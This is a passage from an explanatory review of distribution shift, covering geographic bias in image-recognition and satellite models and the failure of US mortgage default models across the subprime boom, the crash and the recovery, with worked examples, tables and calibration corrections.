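More recent methods report some progress. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) had the best worst-group results in its comparison on both FMoW and PovertyMap. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, argue that looking for one rule that holds everywhere is a mistake when the correct rule varies from place to place. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each known environment. When unlabelled images arrive from a new place, it measures how far their visual style is from that of each known environment, a distance d. It then combines the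 classifiers of the closest environments, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−d / τ)

where a smaller τ favours the closest environments more strongly. This suits satellite images, because unlabelled ones are easy to obtain for almost any country. It relies on the assumption that places that look alike follow similar rules, which could fail for two countries with similar roofs but different levels of wealth. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on FMoW, both overall and averaged over groups, but an average over groups can still hide a weak one.

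### How far the gap has closed

Many developers have relied on more data instead of special training methods. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained at Google DeepMind on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs. All the models received the same total amount of training, with smaller datasets repeated more often, so the comparison isolates the effect of variety.

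The largest model recognized 50.0% of Dollar Street objects when trained on 1 billion pairs, 51.4% with 10 billion and 52.6% with 100 billion. From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, its gap between income groups barely changed, from 32.2 to 32.1 points. The gap narrowed from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the smallest model and widened slightly, from 29.7 to 30.4, for the middle one. On Dollar Street, more data clearly reduced the disparity only for the smallest model, although Wang and colleagues say that more data reduces it.

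The 2019 study found a gap of about 10 points, but its test was much more generous. It used human judges and counted a model as correct if any of its five guesses was right. A gap of around 30 points therefore doesn't mean that recognition has become less equal since then.

The same models did far better on GeoDE, a set of photographs of 40 kinds of object from several world regions. The largest model recognized 95.2% of the objects, with a gap of only 2.7 points between regions. For common objects, the regional gap has almost closed. But GeoDE compares regions, not incomes, and its categories are easier. It includes none of the 100 less common household items, such as calabashes and earthen pots, that Nwatu and colleagues listed.

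DINOv3, which helped driving planners cope with unfamiliar weather, also performs worse on images from poorer homes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 23% drop in performance from the highest income group to the lowest. Its scores for Europe and Africa differed by over 14%, compared with over 17% for its predecessor. On a set of 1,600 Dollar Street images, *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improved recognition for all income groups but gained more points in richer homes.

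Variety helped much more with guessing where a photograph was taken. In the Google DeepMind study, the largest model's accuracy on this task in Dollar Street rose from 40.9% with 10 billion pairs to 46.3% with 100 billion. Chatbots that accept images are often good at this task, but their accuracy also varies by region. Four models named the right city for 56.5% of images from a group of mostly Western countries and 37.4% of those from Africa, according to *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025). The difference was 26.8 points for GPT-4o but only 9.7 for Gemini. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that the newer o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect in North America, Russia and Australia but much less accurate in countries with less training data. Recognizing a place is a different skill from recognizing the objects in it, so these results are weak evidence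 of how well models recognize the objects in Dollar Street.

Some cheaper remedies have shown promise. Developers often filter web data with another model to remove poorly matched images and captions. Wang and colleagues found that this improved results on standard Western tests but worsened them on culturally diverse ones, so filtering less can avoid some of the harm. They also raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training data, which improved results on tests of those languages and of cultural diversity, with little loss on other tests.

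Without changing the models, Nwatu and colleagues searched for images using a description of the object's function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", instead of the word "bed". This narrowed the typical gap between richer and poorer homes by 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model, but CLIP found fewer of the right images overall. Combining the name with the function worked better, improving results in poorer homes and lowering them only slightly in richer ones.

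Large general models have also helped in satellite imaging, but regional differences remain. *GeoBS* (2025) found that these models had much less geographic bias than models built for a single task. But of two satellite models, CROMA was more accurate on average than SatMAE and also much more biased. *CityLens* (2025) tested 17 large vision-language models on estimating social and economic conditions from satellite and street images, and found that they still had major difficulty predicting these accurately across regions.

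## Subprime default models when lenders changed how they lent

What an input indicates can change over time as well as between countries. In the US in the early 2000s, a given credit score on a subprime mortgage came to indicate a higher risk of default than it had a few years earlier. One likely reason is that lenders had changed how they chose borrowers, and the models that predicted defaults had no input for that change.

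Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. They grew from 6% of new US mortgage lending in 2002 to 20% in 2006, according to *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013). The financial crisis that followed began in the subprime market.

### Hard and soft information

A default model uses facts in a loan's record to estimate the probability that the borrower will default. One of the most important is the borrower's credit score, which in the US is usually a FICO score, calculated from the person's history of borrowing and repaying. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The score does not include income or savings.

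Another input is the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A $180,000 loan on a $200,000 home has a ratio of 90%. The record also shows how much proof the borrower gave of income and assets. Full documentation means the lender has proof of both, while low documentation means it has no proof of income and sometimes none of assets.

A common kind of model, logistic regression, adds these facts up with a weight for each and turns the sum z into a probability:

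z = a + b₁ × (credit score) + b₂ × (loan-to-value ratio) + b₃ × (interest rate) + …

probability of default = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000. For loans with full documentation, the weight on the credit score was −0.009, so a score 100 points lower multiplied the odds of default by about 2.5.

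Economists call facts of this kind hard information, because anyone can measure and check them. A loan officer may also have soft information, which is difficult to prove to others. *Subprime mortgage crisis* (University of Michigan, 2009) gives examples such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming up. The officer may also suspect that the appraiser has overvalued the house. *Impact of mortgage soft information in loan pricing on default prediction* (Luong, Scheule and Wanzare, 2022) describes how officers use such knowledge to refuse a loan or charge a higher interest rate.

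Luong and colleagues could not observe soft information directly, so they predicted the interest rate on each mortgage from hard information and treated the difference between the actual and predicted rates as a sign of what the lender knew privately. Borrowers whose rates were higher than predicted were more likely to default. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with risk, since some people bargain badly, but the result suggests that loan officers knew something useful. The difference became less useful for predicting default over time.

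### Why a lender would stop asking

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out about the borrower's job. Selling the loan passes most of that risk on. In securitization, lenders sell their loans to a firm that pools them and sells investors claims on the repayments. This frees the lenders' money for new loans and spreads the risk more widely. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

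The investors see each loan's interest rate and recorded facts but not the loan officer's impressions, so they pay the same price for two loans with the same rate and record. A lender that interviews applicants and rejects some pays for the interviews and loses the sales. Once it expects to sell most of its loans, it does better to skip the interviews and lend to everyone whose record is good enough.

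For example, suppose that an interview costs $200 and leads the lender to refuse one applicant in 20. Each of the refused applicants would have cost the lender $20,000, on average, if it had made the loan and kept it. A lender that keeps all its loans then saves an average of $1,000 per interview. If it sells a share s of its loans, it saves only

(1 − s) × $1,000.

If the lender sells 30% of its loans, the 1997 share, an interview saves it $700 and is worthwhile. If it sells 85%, the 2006 share, the interview saves $150, which is less than it costs. Interviewing stops being worthwhile once the lender sells more than 80% of its loans, or sooner, because it also earns something on each sale.

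The theory in the 2009 paper has similar thresholds. It assumes that the lender doesn't know in advance which loans it will have to keep, so a lender that keeps many has to screen every loan. Investors in the theory expect worse borrowers and so pay less for the loans, but a careful lender still gets no reward because it can't prove that it was careful.

### Two borrowers with the same record

In an invented example, Ana and Joe each apply for a mortgage. Both have a credit score of 600, a loan-to-value ratio of 90% and low documentation. Ana has a secure job, but Joe's employer is about to close the factory where he works. Of every 100 applicants with this record, 75 are like Ana and have an 8% chance of default, while 25 are like Joe and have a 40% chance.

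| | Old practice | New practice |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people like Ana | 75 | 75 |
| Loans to people like Joe | 0 | 25 |
| Expected defaults | 6 | 16 |
| Default rate | 8% | 16% |
| Rate the old model predicts | 8% | 8% |

Ana and Joe apply for loans with the same record on paper. Under the old practice, a loan officer calls Joe's employer and refuses him a loan. A model fitted to the resulting loans learns that people with this record default 8% of the time, which is true of those who got loans. Under the new practice, nobody calls employers, so both applicants get loans and the default rate doubles, even though Ana and Joe are no riskier than before.

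The new practice has caused a concept shift. If x stands for the recorded facts and s for the soft information, the default rate for a given record is

p(default | x) = the sum, over all values of s, of p(default | x, s) × p(s | x).

Only the second factor, p(s | x), has changed, because it describes the people who received loans and the lender no longer filters applicants. If the model had s as an input, it would face only a covariate shift, as in the example of the hypothetical lender whose application form recorded each applicant's group. Even then, it could not learn the default rate of people like Joe, because its data would include no past loans to them.

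### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind about economic policy. Governments were using statistical patterns in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people adapt to a new policy, which can change those patterns. A more elaborate model doesn't solve this problem. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the models Lucas criticized were already dynamic, and that his objection concerned the data behind them.

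In the mortgage market, incentives changed mainly because lenders sold more of their loans, not because of a new policy. Rajan and colleagues argue that regulation could have a similar effect. Under the Basel II international banking rules, the capital a bank must hold against its loans depends partly on their estimated probability of default. If those estimates use only recorded facts, banks have a reason to make loans that look safe on paper.

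### A model from the 1990s meets the loans of 2006

Rajan and colleagues tested the argument on about 2.9 million securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They fitted their model on loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. They then ran an out-of-time test, keeping the weights fixed and predicting defaults within two years on loans from the later period of 2001 to 2006, when the share averaged about 70%.

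The detailed figures are from the January 2009 draft. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), draws the same conclusion about the direction of the error and the borrowers most affected. The table shows results by vintage, meaning all the loans issued in one year. For the last two columns, the researchers used a separate model for each type of documentation and refitted it each year on all earlier vintages.

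| Vintage | Actual default rate | Rate predicted by the 1997–2000 model | Underprediction after refitting, low documentation | Underprediction after refitting, full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |
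| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 10.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 20.1 points | 9.8 points |

The old model predicted fewer than a quarter of the defaults among the 2006 loans. Its error was already growing between 2001 and 2003, when the actual default rate was falling. The data ended in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans were two years old, so their final default rate was probably higher.

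If lost soft information caused the model's error, the error should have been largest for the loans where loan officers had once relied most on that information, and it was. Among the 2006 loans, the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the credit score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher. From 2003 onwards, the error was also larger for loans with low documentation, where the lender had fewer hard facts. The 2001 and 2002 loans fit this explanation less well, because documentation made almost no difference to their error.

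Falling interest rates may be a simpler explanation for some of the error. The model used each loan's interest rate as an input without subtracting the general level of rates, and US mortgage rates fell by roughly two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. With the model's weights, a fall of that size cuts the predicted odds of default by about 37% for a fully documented loan, even if the borrower is just as risky as before. The comparison between low and full documentation is less vulnerable to this problem because rates fell for both.

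The recorded data may also have become less reliable. Keys and colleagues cite research by Ben-David suggesting that some sellers inflated the reported prices of homes. A $180,000 loan on a house with a reported price of $200,000 has a loan-to-value ratio of 90%, but if the house is worth $180,000, the true ratio is 100%. A lender that planned to keep the loan would have had more reason to check the price than one that planned to sell it.

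### Signs of the change in interest rates

Interest rates provide evidence that doesn't depend on defaults. Two borrowers with the same record may pay different rates when loan officers use soft information, but their rates should converge when lenders rely on the record alone.

In the 2009 draft, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates among loans from 1997 and almost 50% among loans from 2006. Keys and colleagues, including two of the study's three authors, later gave revised figures of 9% for 1997–2000 and 46% for 2006. The revision is smaller than the change from 3% to 9% suggests, because the draft's figures for 1997 to 2000 were 3%, 7%, 8% and 14%, which average 8%.

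Borrowers with the same credit score also began paying more similar interest rates. For scores from 500 to 599, the standard deviation of rates shrank by about 7% of its average level each year, compared with 2.5% for higher scores. Rajan and colleagues use this to argue against another explanation, that cheaper funding let lenders knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier should have charged them more, which would have spread the rates out.

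The share of explained variation could also have risen because credit scores became more informative, but better scores alone would not make a default model predict too few defaults.

### The placebo test

A default model can fail on later loans simply because time has passed. To check for this, Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on low-documentation loans from the period when lenders still sold relatively few. They fitted one model on loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults among 1999 loans, and another on loans from 1997 to 1999 to predict defaults among 2000 loans. The actual default rates were 11.0% and 11.9%, and the predictions were too low by only 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. Neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the errors were not concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores or high loan-to-value ratios.

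The placebo test used only one-year-ahead predictions, so the fairest comparison is with the models that the researchers refitted each year. For low-documentation loans, the error in those models rose from 1.0 points for 2000 to 3.4 for 2001. That fits the theory, but the US economy also went into recession in 2001, which might explain why the errors for low- and full-documentation loans were so similar at first.

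### Did falling house prices do most of the damage?

A borrower who loses a job while house prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan. If the house is worth less than the debt, which economists call negative equity, the sale won't cover the loan. *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis* (Palmer, 2015) notes that subprime loans from 2006 and 2007 were about three times as likely to default within three years as those from 2003 and 2004. Palmer attributes a large part of the increase to falling house prices, which left more of the later borrowers with negative equity.

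This would also be a concept shift, but here the missing input is the price of Joe's house two years later. No one could have looked that up in advance, whereas a loan officer could have found out about his job.

Rajan and colleagues gave their model information about the future by adding, for each loan, the actual change in average house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years. In the models refitted each year, this reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so about half of the error remained. House prices cannot explain the errors for loans from 2001 to 2004, because the extra input made little difference for those loans and the national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

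House prices may still explain more than half of the models' later errors. A state average hides neighbourhoods where prices fell much further. The models had also learned the effect of house prices mostly from years when prices rose. Most borrowers can still sell when price growth slows from 10% to 5%, whereas a 20% fall can trap a large share of them at once. A model fitted to changes in the rate of growth may therefore badly underestimate the effect of a fall. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that loan sales and house prices may have made each other's effects worse, and their test does not separate these effects.

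Comparing loans just above and just below a credit score of 620 gives better evidence that loan sales mattered, because house prices should be the same for both groups. Investors commonly treated 620 as the line between stronger and weaker borrowers. Keys and colleagues report that lenders securitized nearly twice as many low-documentation loans just above the line as just below it, and sold the ones above it more than a month faster. The loans just above the line defaulted significantly more often, although a borrower with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than one with 619. The files of one large subprime lender showed more self-employed borrowers just above the line, which the lender had not told investors.

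Bubb and Kaufman dispute this reading. They argue that lenders used 620 as their own cut-off for how carefully to check an applicant, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. Keys and colleagues reply that Bubb and Kaufman mixed loans from different markets. Their more persuasive reply concerns New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending made loans harder to sell for a time. The difference in defaults at 620 disappeared while the laws were in force and returned after the states weakened them, which should not have happened if the cut-off were unrelated to loan sales.

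The comparison at 620 makes it likely that selling loans reduced screening, at least for low-documentation loans, but it cannot show how many of the crisis defaults were caused by weaker screening. Falling house prices were probably at least as important for the 2005 and 2006 loans.

### Predictable in kind, but not in size

Rajan and colleagues call the breakdown "systematic, and therefore predictable". Anyone who understood the lenders' incentives could work out that a model from the 1990s would predict too few defaults, and that its errors would be largest for borrowers with low scores and little documentation. The researchers made this argument after the crisis, with the benefit of hindsight, but some warning signs were visible earlier. The share of loans that lenders sold was public, and the share of interest-rate variation explained by recorded facts had risen from 14% in 2000 to 32%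 by 2003.

Nobody could tell from those signs how large the error would be. In the example of Ana and Joe, the new default rate is about 11% if a tenth of applicants are like Joe, 16% if a quarter are, and about 21% if two-fifths are. The old loan records don't include the people whom lenders refused, so they are consistent with all three rates. Estimating the effect requires data on defaults among loans made under the new practice, and those defaults take years to appear.

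Refitting the model each year reduced the average error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans, but the errors were still too large. A lender could not have done even this well at the time, because the model for 2006 loans was fitted to the two-year results of 2005 loans, which were not complete until 2007. Using a longer history can make the predictions worse, because it adds loans from the period when lenders still screened carefully.

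The rating agencies, which judged how safe the pooled loans were for investors, apparently did not allow for the change in lending. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009) reports that they based their default probabilities partly on data from 1990 to 2000, when home prices were rising and few mortgages defaulted. Investors in the top-rated part of a pool are protected by a cushion, the set share of losses that other investors absorb first. If the agencies had foreseen the models' errors, they should have demanded a bigger cushion for the pools where those errors would be largest, but Rajan and colleagues found little sign of this in pools from 2005 and 2006. Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies, raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

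Rajan and colleagues recommend extra caution when incentives have changed and the results are not yet known. A lender could add a margin to every predicted default rate, though it would have to guess how large. Keys and colleagues would rather change the incentives, for example by making lenders keep part of the risk of the loans they sell. They also found no jump in defaults at a credit score of 620 among fully documented loans, which suggests that requiring proof of income leaves less for a careless lender to miss. These measures would not protect a model from every change in lending, since models also misjudged borrowers after the market for securitized subprime loans had collapsed.

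## Mortgage default models across boom, crash and recovery

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on the wider US mortgage market, including the years after subprime lending collapsed. The models predicted too few defaults when they were trained on good years and tested on bad ones, and far too many in the reverse case. Testing the wider market is useful because default models might have failed on subprime loans for reasons that don't apply to other mortgages.

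### Training on one year, testing on another

Kiefer and Mayock used repayment records for about 24 million mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016 to borrowers of all credit qualities. About 11 million of the loans paid for a home purchase, and the rest refinanced an existing mortgage. A loan counted as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, went bankrupt or entered foreclosure, or the lender wrote the loan off. The default rate on purchase loans rose from 3.5% for those issued in 2004 to 11.8% for those issued in 2007, then fell to 1.4% for those issued in 2015.

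The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to each vintage, using facts known when the lender made the loan, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. Each model then predicted defaults in all 13 vintages, which gave 169 combinations of training and test year. They measured the error as

100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults.

A model that predicts a third of the actual number of defaults has an error of −67%, and one that predicts three times the actual number has an error of +200%. The error cannot go below −100%, but it has no upper limit.

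They also fitted "perfect foresight" models using the actual changes in local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the 24 months after each loan. These models show how much an ideal economic forecast would help. The table gives errors for purchase loans, with a dash where the paper states no figure.

| Training vintage (default rate) | Test vintage (default rate) | Error | Error with perfect foresight |
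|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 (8.6%) | 2007 (11.8%) | −37% | −12% |
| 2007 (11.8%) | 2006 (8.6%) | +47% | – |
| 2007 (11.8%) | 2008 (8.4%) | +12% | – |
| 2007 (11.8%) | 2015 (1.4%) | +363% | – |
| 2015 (1.4%) | 2007 (11.8%) | −84% | – |
| 2005 (5.1%) | 2015 (1.4%) | – | +109% |
| 2015 (1.4%) | 2005 (5.1%) | – | −74% |
| 2009 (3.8%) | 2015 (1.4%) | – | +42% |

The models' errors depended more on how much economic conditions had changed than on the age of the model. After only one year, the 2006 model missed more than a third of the defaults on 2007 purchase loans. On 2007 refinance loans, the 2006 model missed 52% of defaults, and 32% even with perfect foresight. The model trained on 2012 purchase loans had errors of only −20% to +5% on the next four vintages, when the economy was steadier.

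Rajan and colleagues blamed lenders' incentives for the models' failure on subprime loans. Those incentives may have contributed to the errors before the crisis, but they cannot explain the later errors, because the market for privately securitized mortgages had almost disappeared by then.

### Did a more flexible model do better?

Logistic regression might fail because its formula is too simple, so Kiefer and Mayock also trained random forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts loans by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the credit score is above 680. Even with perfect foresight, the forests typically did worse than logistic regression with the same information.

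The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forests. The researchers trained each of the 2,000 trees on equal numbers of defaulted and repaid loans, so the training samples did not reflect how common defaults were that year. The forest labelled a loan a default if at least 70% of the trees voted that way, a threshold the researchers had chosen using 2004 loans. They then counted these labels instead of adding up probabilities.

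Although the 2007 purchase loans were the worst vintage, the forest trained on them predicted only 543 defaults among the 2015 loans, which actually had 9,619. The logistic regression trained on the same loans, without perfect foresight, predicted more than four times the actual number. Kiefer and Mayock report that forests trained on the original mix of loans did even worse, so rebalancing was not the only problem. The forests' errors may partly reflect the voting threshold, and they are weak evidence about machine learning in general.

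### Why the same down payment carried a different risk

The logistic regressions weighted the same facts very differently in different years. In the model for 2007 purchase loans, borrowing more than 99% of a home's value raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing 60% or less. In the 2016 model, the increase was only 0.9 points. A credit score above 800, compared with one of 550 or less, lowered the chance of default by 36 points in 2007 and 4.8 points in 2016.

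A label shift would produce some of this change. Defaults were about 6.5 times rarer among the 2016 loans, so differences in default rates between groups of borrowers should also have been smaller. The credit-score effect shrank by a similar factor, about 7.5, but the loan-to-value effect shrank by a factor of about 20. A small down payment had therefore become a much weaker sign of risk, even allowing for the lower default rate.

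Kiefer and Mayock explain this by looking at what makes people default. On one theory, borrowers default when they have negative equity. On another, they default only if they also run short of cash, for example after losing a job. A model cannot observe these events in advance, so it uses the facts on the application as clues to them. In a simplified form, with x as the loan-to-value ratio,

default = β₀ + β₁ × (negative equity)

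negative equity = δ₀ + δ₁ × x

and therefore

default = (β₀ + β₁δ₀) + β₁δ₁ × x.

The effect of negative equity on default, β₁, may be the same in every year. But δ₁, the link between the original loan-to-value ratio and later negative equity, depends on house prices. The model learns only the product β₁δ₁, so its predictions become inaccurate when δ₁ changes.

House prices fell by an average of 12% in the two years after the 2007 purchase loans and rose by about 12% after the 2016 ones. Ignoring repayments, a loan for 95% of a home's original value would equal 108% of its new value after the fall, or 85% after the rise. A loan for 70% would equal 80% or 63%. Only the larger loan leads to negative equity, and only after the fall.

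This also suggests why perfect foresight did not remove the errors. The models appear to have included house-price changes as a separate term, which multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor. But a fall in prices most harms people who borrowed nearly the full value of their homes. County averages, like the state averages in the subprime study, also miss local falls.

### Evidence from household finances

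Loan records don't show what happens to a family's finances after it takes out a mortgage, so Kiefer and Mayock tested their explanation with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same American families repeatedly. Using interviews held every two years from 1999 to 2017, they compared each family's debts at one interview with its situation at the next, leaving out families that had moved.

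Around 2000, a family that owed 10 percentage points more of its home's value was about 1 point more likely to have negative equity two years later. The increase was 5.3 points for families interviewed in 2009 and 1.5 points for those interviewed in 2015. In a small group of 108 families who had taken out a mortgage in 2007, about 2% had negative equity that year and 25% had it by 2009.

The share of income spent on mortgage payments was a much steadier predictor. A family that spent the average 17% could expect to spend 15% or 16% two years later, whatever the year. This fits the idea that house prices caused much of the instability, since they don't affect the payments on a fixed-rate loan.

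The survey evidence is limited because it links debts to later negative equity, not to actual defaults, and relies on owners' estimates of their homes' value. Kiefer and Mayock also suggest a version of Lucas's argument, in which how much people borrow depends on how they expect house prices to change, and the accuracy of those expectations varies over time. That is plausible, but the survey of family finances does not test it.

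### Training across the whole cycle

If the weights vary with the economy, a developer could train on many years and get weights that are roughly right on average. Kiefer and Mayock tested this by training on every vintage except one and predicting the missing one. This is easier than a real forecast, because the model for 2005 loans, for example, also learned from loans made in 2006 and later. The table shows errors for purchase loans.

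| Test vintage | Actual default rate | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with perfect foresight | Random forest with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5% | +94% | −14% | +114% |
| 2006 | 8.6% | −29% | −16% | +157% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2008 | 8.4% | −45% | −6% | +177% |
| 2010 | 3.3% | +30% | +18% | +135% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | +68% | −1% | +4% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | +111% | +32% | −27% |
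| 2016 | 1.8% | +62% | +5% | −86% |

Without economic data, logistic regression trained across the cycle avoided the worst errors but was still inaccurate. Its error on the 2015 loans was +111%, compared with +363% for the model trained only on 2007. The models trained on single years were off by 96% on average, slightly less than the model trained across the cycle.

Combining many years of data with perfect foresight worked far better. For purchase loans, no vintage had an error larger than about 32%, and the error for 2007 was only −4%. This is partly because the data included loans from 2006 and 2008, which went through the same crash, so the result doesn't show that a model could have predicted the crash from earlier data.

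Defaults on refinance loans remained hard to predict. With perfect foresight, the pooled model predicted 563% too many defaults for 2015 and 79% too few for 2007. The second figure may be a mistake in the paper, which gives the same number for the model without economic data.

Random forests hardly benefited from pooling. It prevented their most extreme underpredictions, but the pooled forest for 2007 purchase loans predicted more than three times as many defaults as occurred, a larger overprediction than any forest trained on a single year had made for that vintage. The researchers did not find out why, but the fixed voting threshold is one possible cause.

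### Correcting the default rate

Kiefer and Mayock measured whether models predicted the right number of defaults, but not whether they ranked borrowers in the right order. An October 2026 study of loans bought by Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, helps separate these two kinds of accuracy.

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, scored each loan 12 months after the lender issued it and predicted whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the following 24 months. Borrowers fell that far behind on 1.3% of loans from 2004, 9.8% of loans from 2007 and 0.4% of loans from 2010.

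Suppose a model has learned from the 2004 loans and a lender wants to use it on the 2007 loans. If the change is a pure label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies every borrower's odds of default by

(0.098 / 0.902) / (0.013 / 0.987) ≈ 8.2.

A loan with a predicted risk of 5% has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 8.2 gives odds of about 0.43, which is a risk of 30%. In a logistic regression, this correction adds about 2.1 to the sum z for every loan.

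| Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |

The order of the loans stays the same, so the AUC does too. But a lender that wants to accept only loans with a default risk below 5% would now have to refuse every loan that the old model scored above about 0.6%. Lenders also use the probabilities to set interest rates and loss reserves, so they need more than a correct ranking.

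The correction assumes pure label shift, but the changing weight on the loan-to-value ratio suggests that a fall in house prices raises the odds of default more for some borrowers than for others. If so, the correction would overstate the risk for borrowers with large down payments and understate it for those with small ones. The lender also needs the new default rate, which was not fully known for the 2007 loans until the end of 2010.

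Under pure label shift, a lender could in principle estimate the new default rate earlier from the applications alone, because they would look more like those of past defaulters. In practice, the signal may be too weak. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, the average credit score on purchase loans fell only 4 points between 2004 and 2007, while the default rate more than tripled. The average score then rose 17 points by 2010, as lenders became stricter.

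### When the ranking survives

Several studies have found that models keep ranking borrowers well when conditions change. Tan's basic model had an AUC of 0.885 when the training and test loans came from the same mix of years. It still reached 0.857 on loans from 2007 to 2009 after training only on loans from 2004 and 2005.

In *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), Albanesi and Vamossy report that their deep-learning model had a high AUC in every period they tested. The model uses credit-report data, which includes past repayment. That makes the task easier than judging a new mortgage from the application, because someone who has recently missed payments is likely to miss more, whether in a boom or a recession.

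Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues examined calibration as well as ranking in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (September 2026). They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 personal loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016, all from LendingClub, an American online lender. The recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%.

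No model's AUC fell. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and from 0.62 to 0.66 on the 2016 loans. These scores are modest, so the models had little ranking ability to lose. Models trained on the 2016 loans scored only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, which suggests that the relation between the inputs and default had not changed much.

The predicted probabilities were less accurate on the later loans. The Brier score rose by between about 0.047 and 0.049. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so higher is worse. Most of the rise comes from defaults being more common, which makes outcomes harder to predict, rather than from the models' age. Always predicting the correct overall default rate would give a score of 0.156 × 0.844 = 0.132 on the earlier loans and 0.233 × 0.767 = 0.179 on the later ones,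 a rise of 0.047.

Calibration error is better evidence. To measure it, Shoeibi and colleagues sorted the loans into ten groups by predicted risk and compared the predicted and actual default rates in each. The average gap was 7 to 8 percentage points on the 2016 loans. When they added the same number to every loan's log-odds, so that the average prediction matched the actual default rate, the gap shrank to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. This is the same correction as in the Fannie Mae example. It worked well here, but they had to use the 2016 default rate to make it.

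The audit could still have missed smaller changes in how the inputs relate to default. When the researchers deliberately altered the 2016 outcomes, only the largest alteration, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes, produced a clear response, and only in the random forests.

### What economic data added

Tan also tested whether two economic series, the national unemployment rate and the recent change in house prices, could improve the ranking in a crisis. Simply adding them as inputs lowered the AUC on the 2007–2009 loans by 0.002, but raised it by 0.017 when training and test loans came from the same mix of years.

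The difference probably arises because the model consisted of many small decision trees. In the boom years used for training, unemployment stayed between 4.4% and 5.6%. A tree can only split the data at values within the range of its training data, so it treats the crisis level of 10% the same as 5.6%.

The same data helped when they changed how the model interpreted each borrower's payment history. A standard way to summarize such a history is a running total in which old problems gradually fade:

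e(t) = a × e(t−1) + g(x(t))

Here x(t) measures the borrower's trouble in month t, such as how far behind the payments are, and g converts it into a risk score. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly past trouble fades. In simplified form, Tan's version lets the economic data z(t) adjust both parts:

e(t) = a(z(t)) × e(t−1) + c(z(t)) × g(x(t))

A missed payment can then raise a borrower's risk score by more, and for longer, when unemployment is high. The design still guarantees that more trouble never lowers the score, a property that lenders' internal reviewers commonly expect.

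This raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021 across five training runs. The gain was 0.006 to 0.013 on loans bought by Freddie Mac, a similar company, and was also small on Fannie Mae loans from the pandemic years. A model given the date instead of the economic data ranked the crisis loans worse than a model given neither, so the date alone does not explain the gain.

Most of the crisis gain came from comparing loans made in different years. The model had in effect learned that a loan from one year was riskier than a similar loan from another. In a test with state-level data, Tan found no reliable improvement when comparing loans made in the same year. A lender choosing among this month's applicants would therefore gain little.

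Tan calculates that a lender approving 80% of the crisis loans would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approvals. But the model requires a year of payment history, which is available only after the lender has paid out the money. The method looks more useful for setting aside reserves or buying existing loans. Setting reserves would also require good calibration, which the study did not measure.

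### Waiting for defaults

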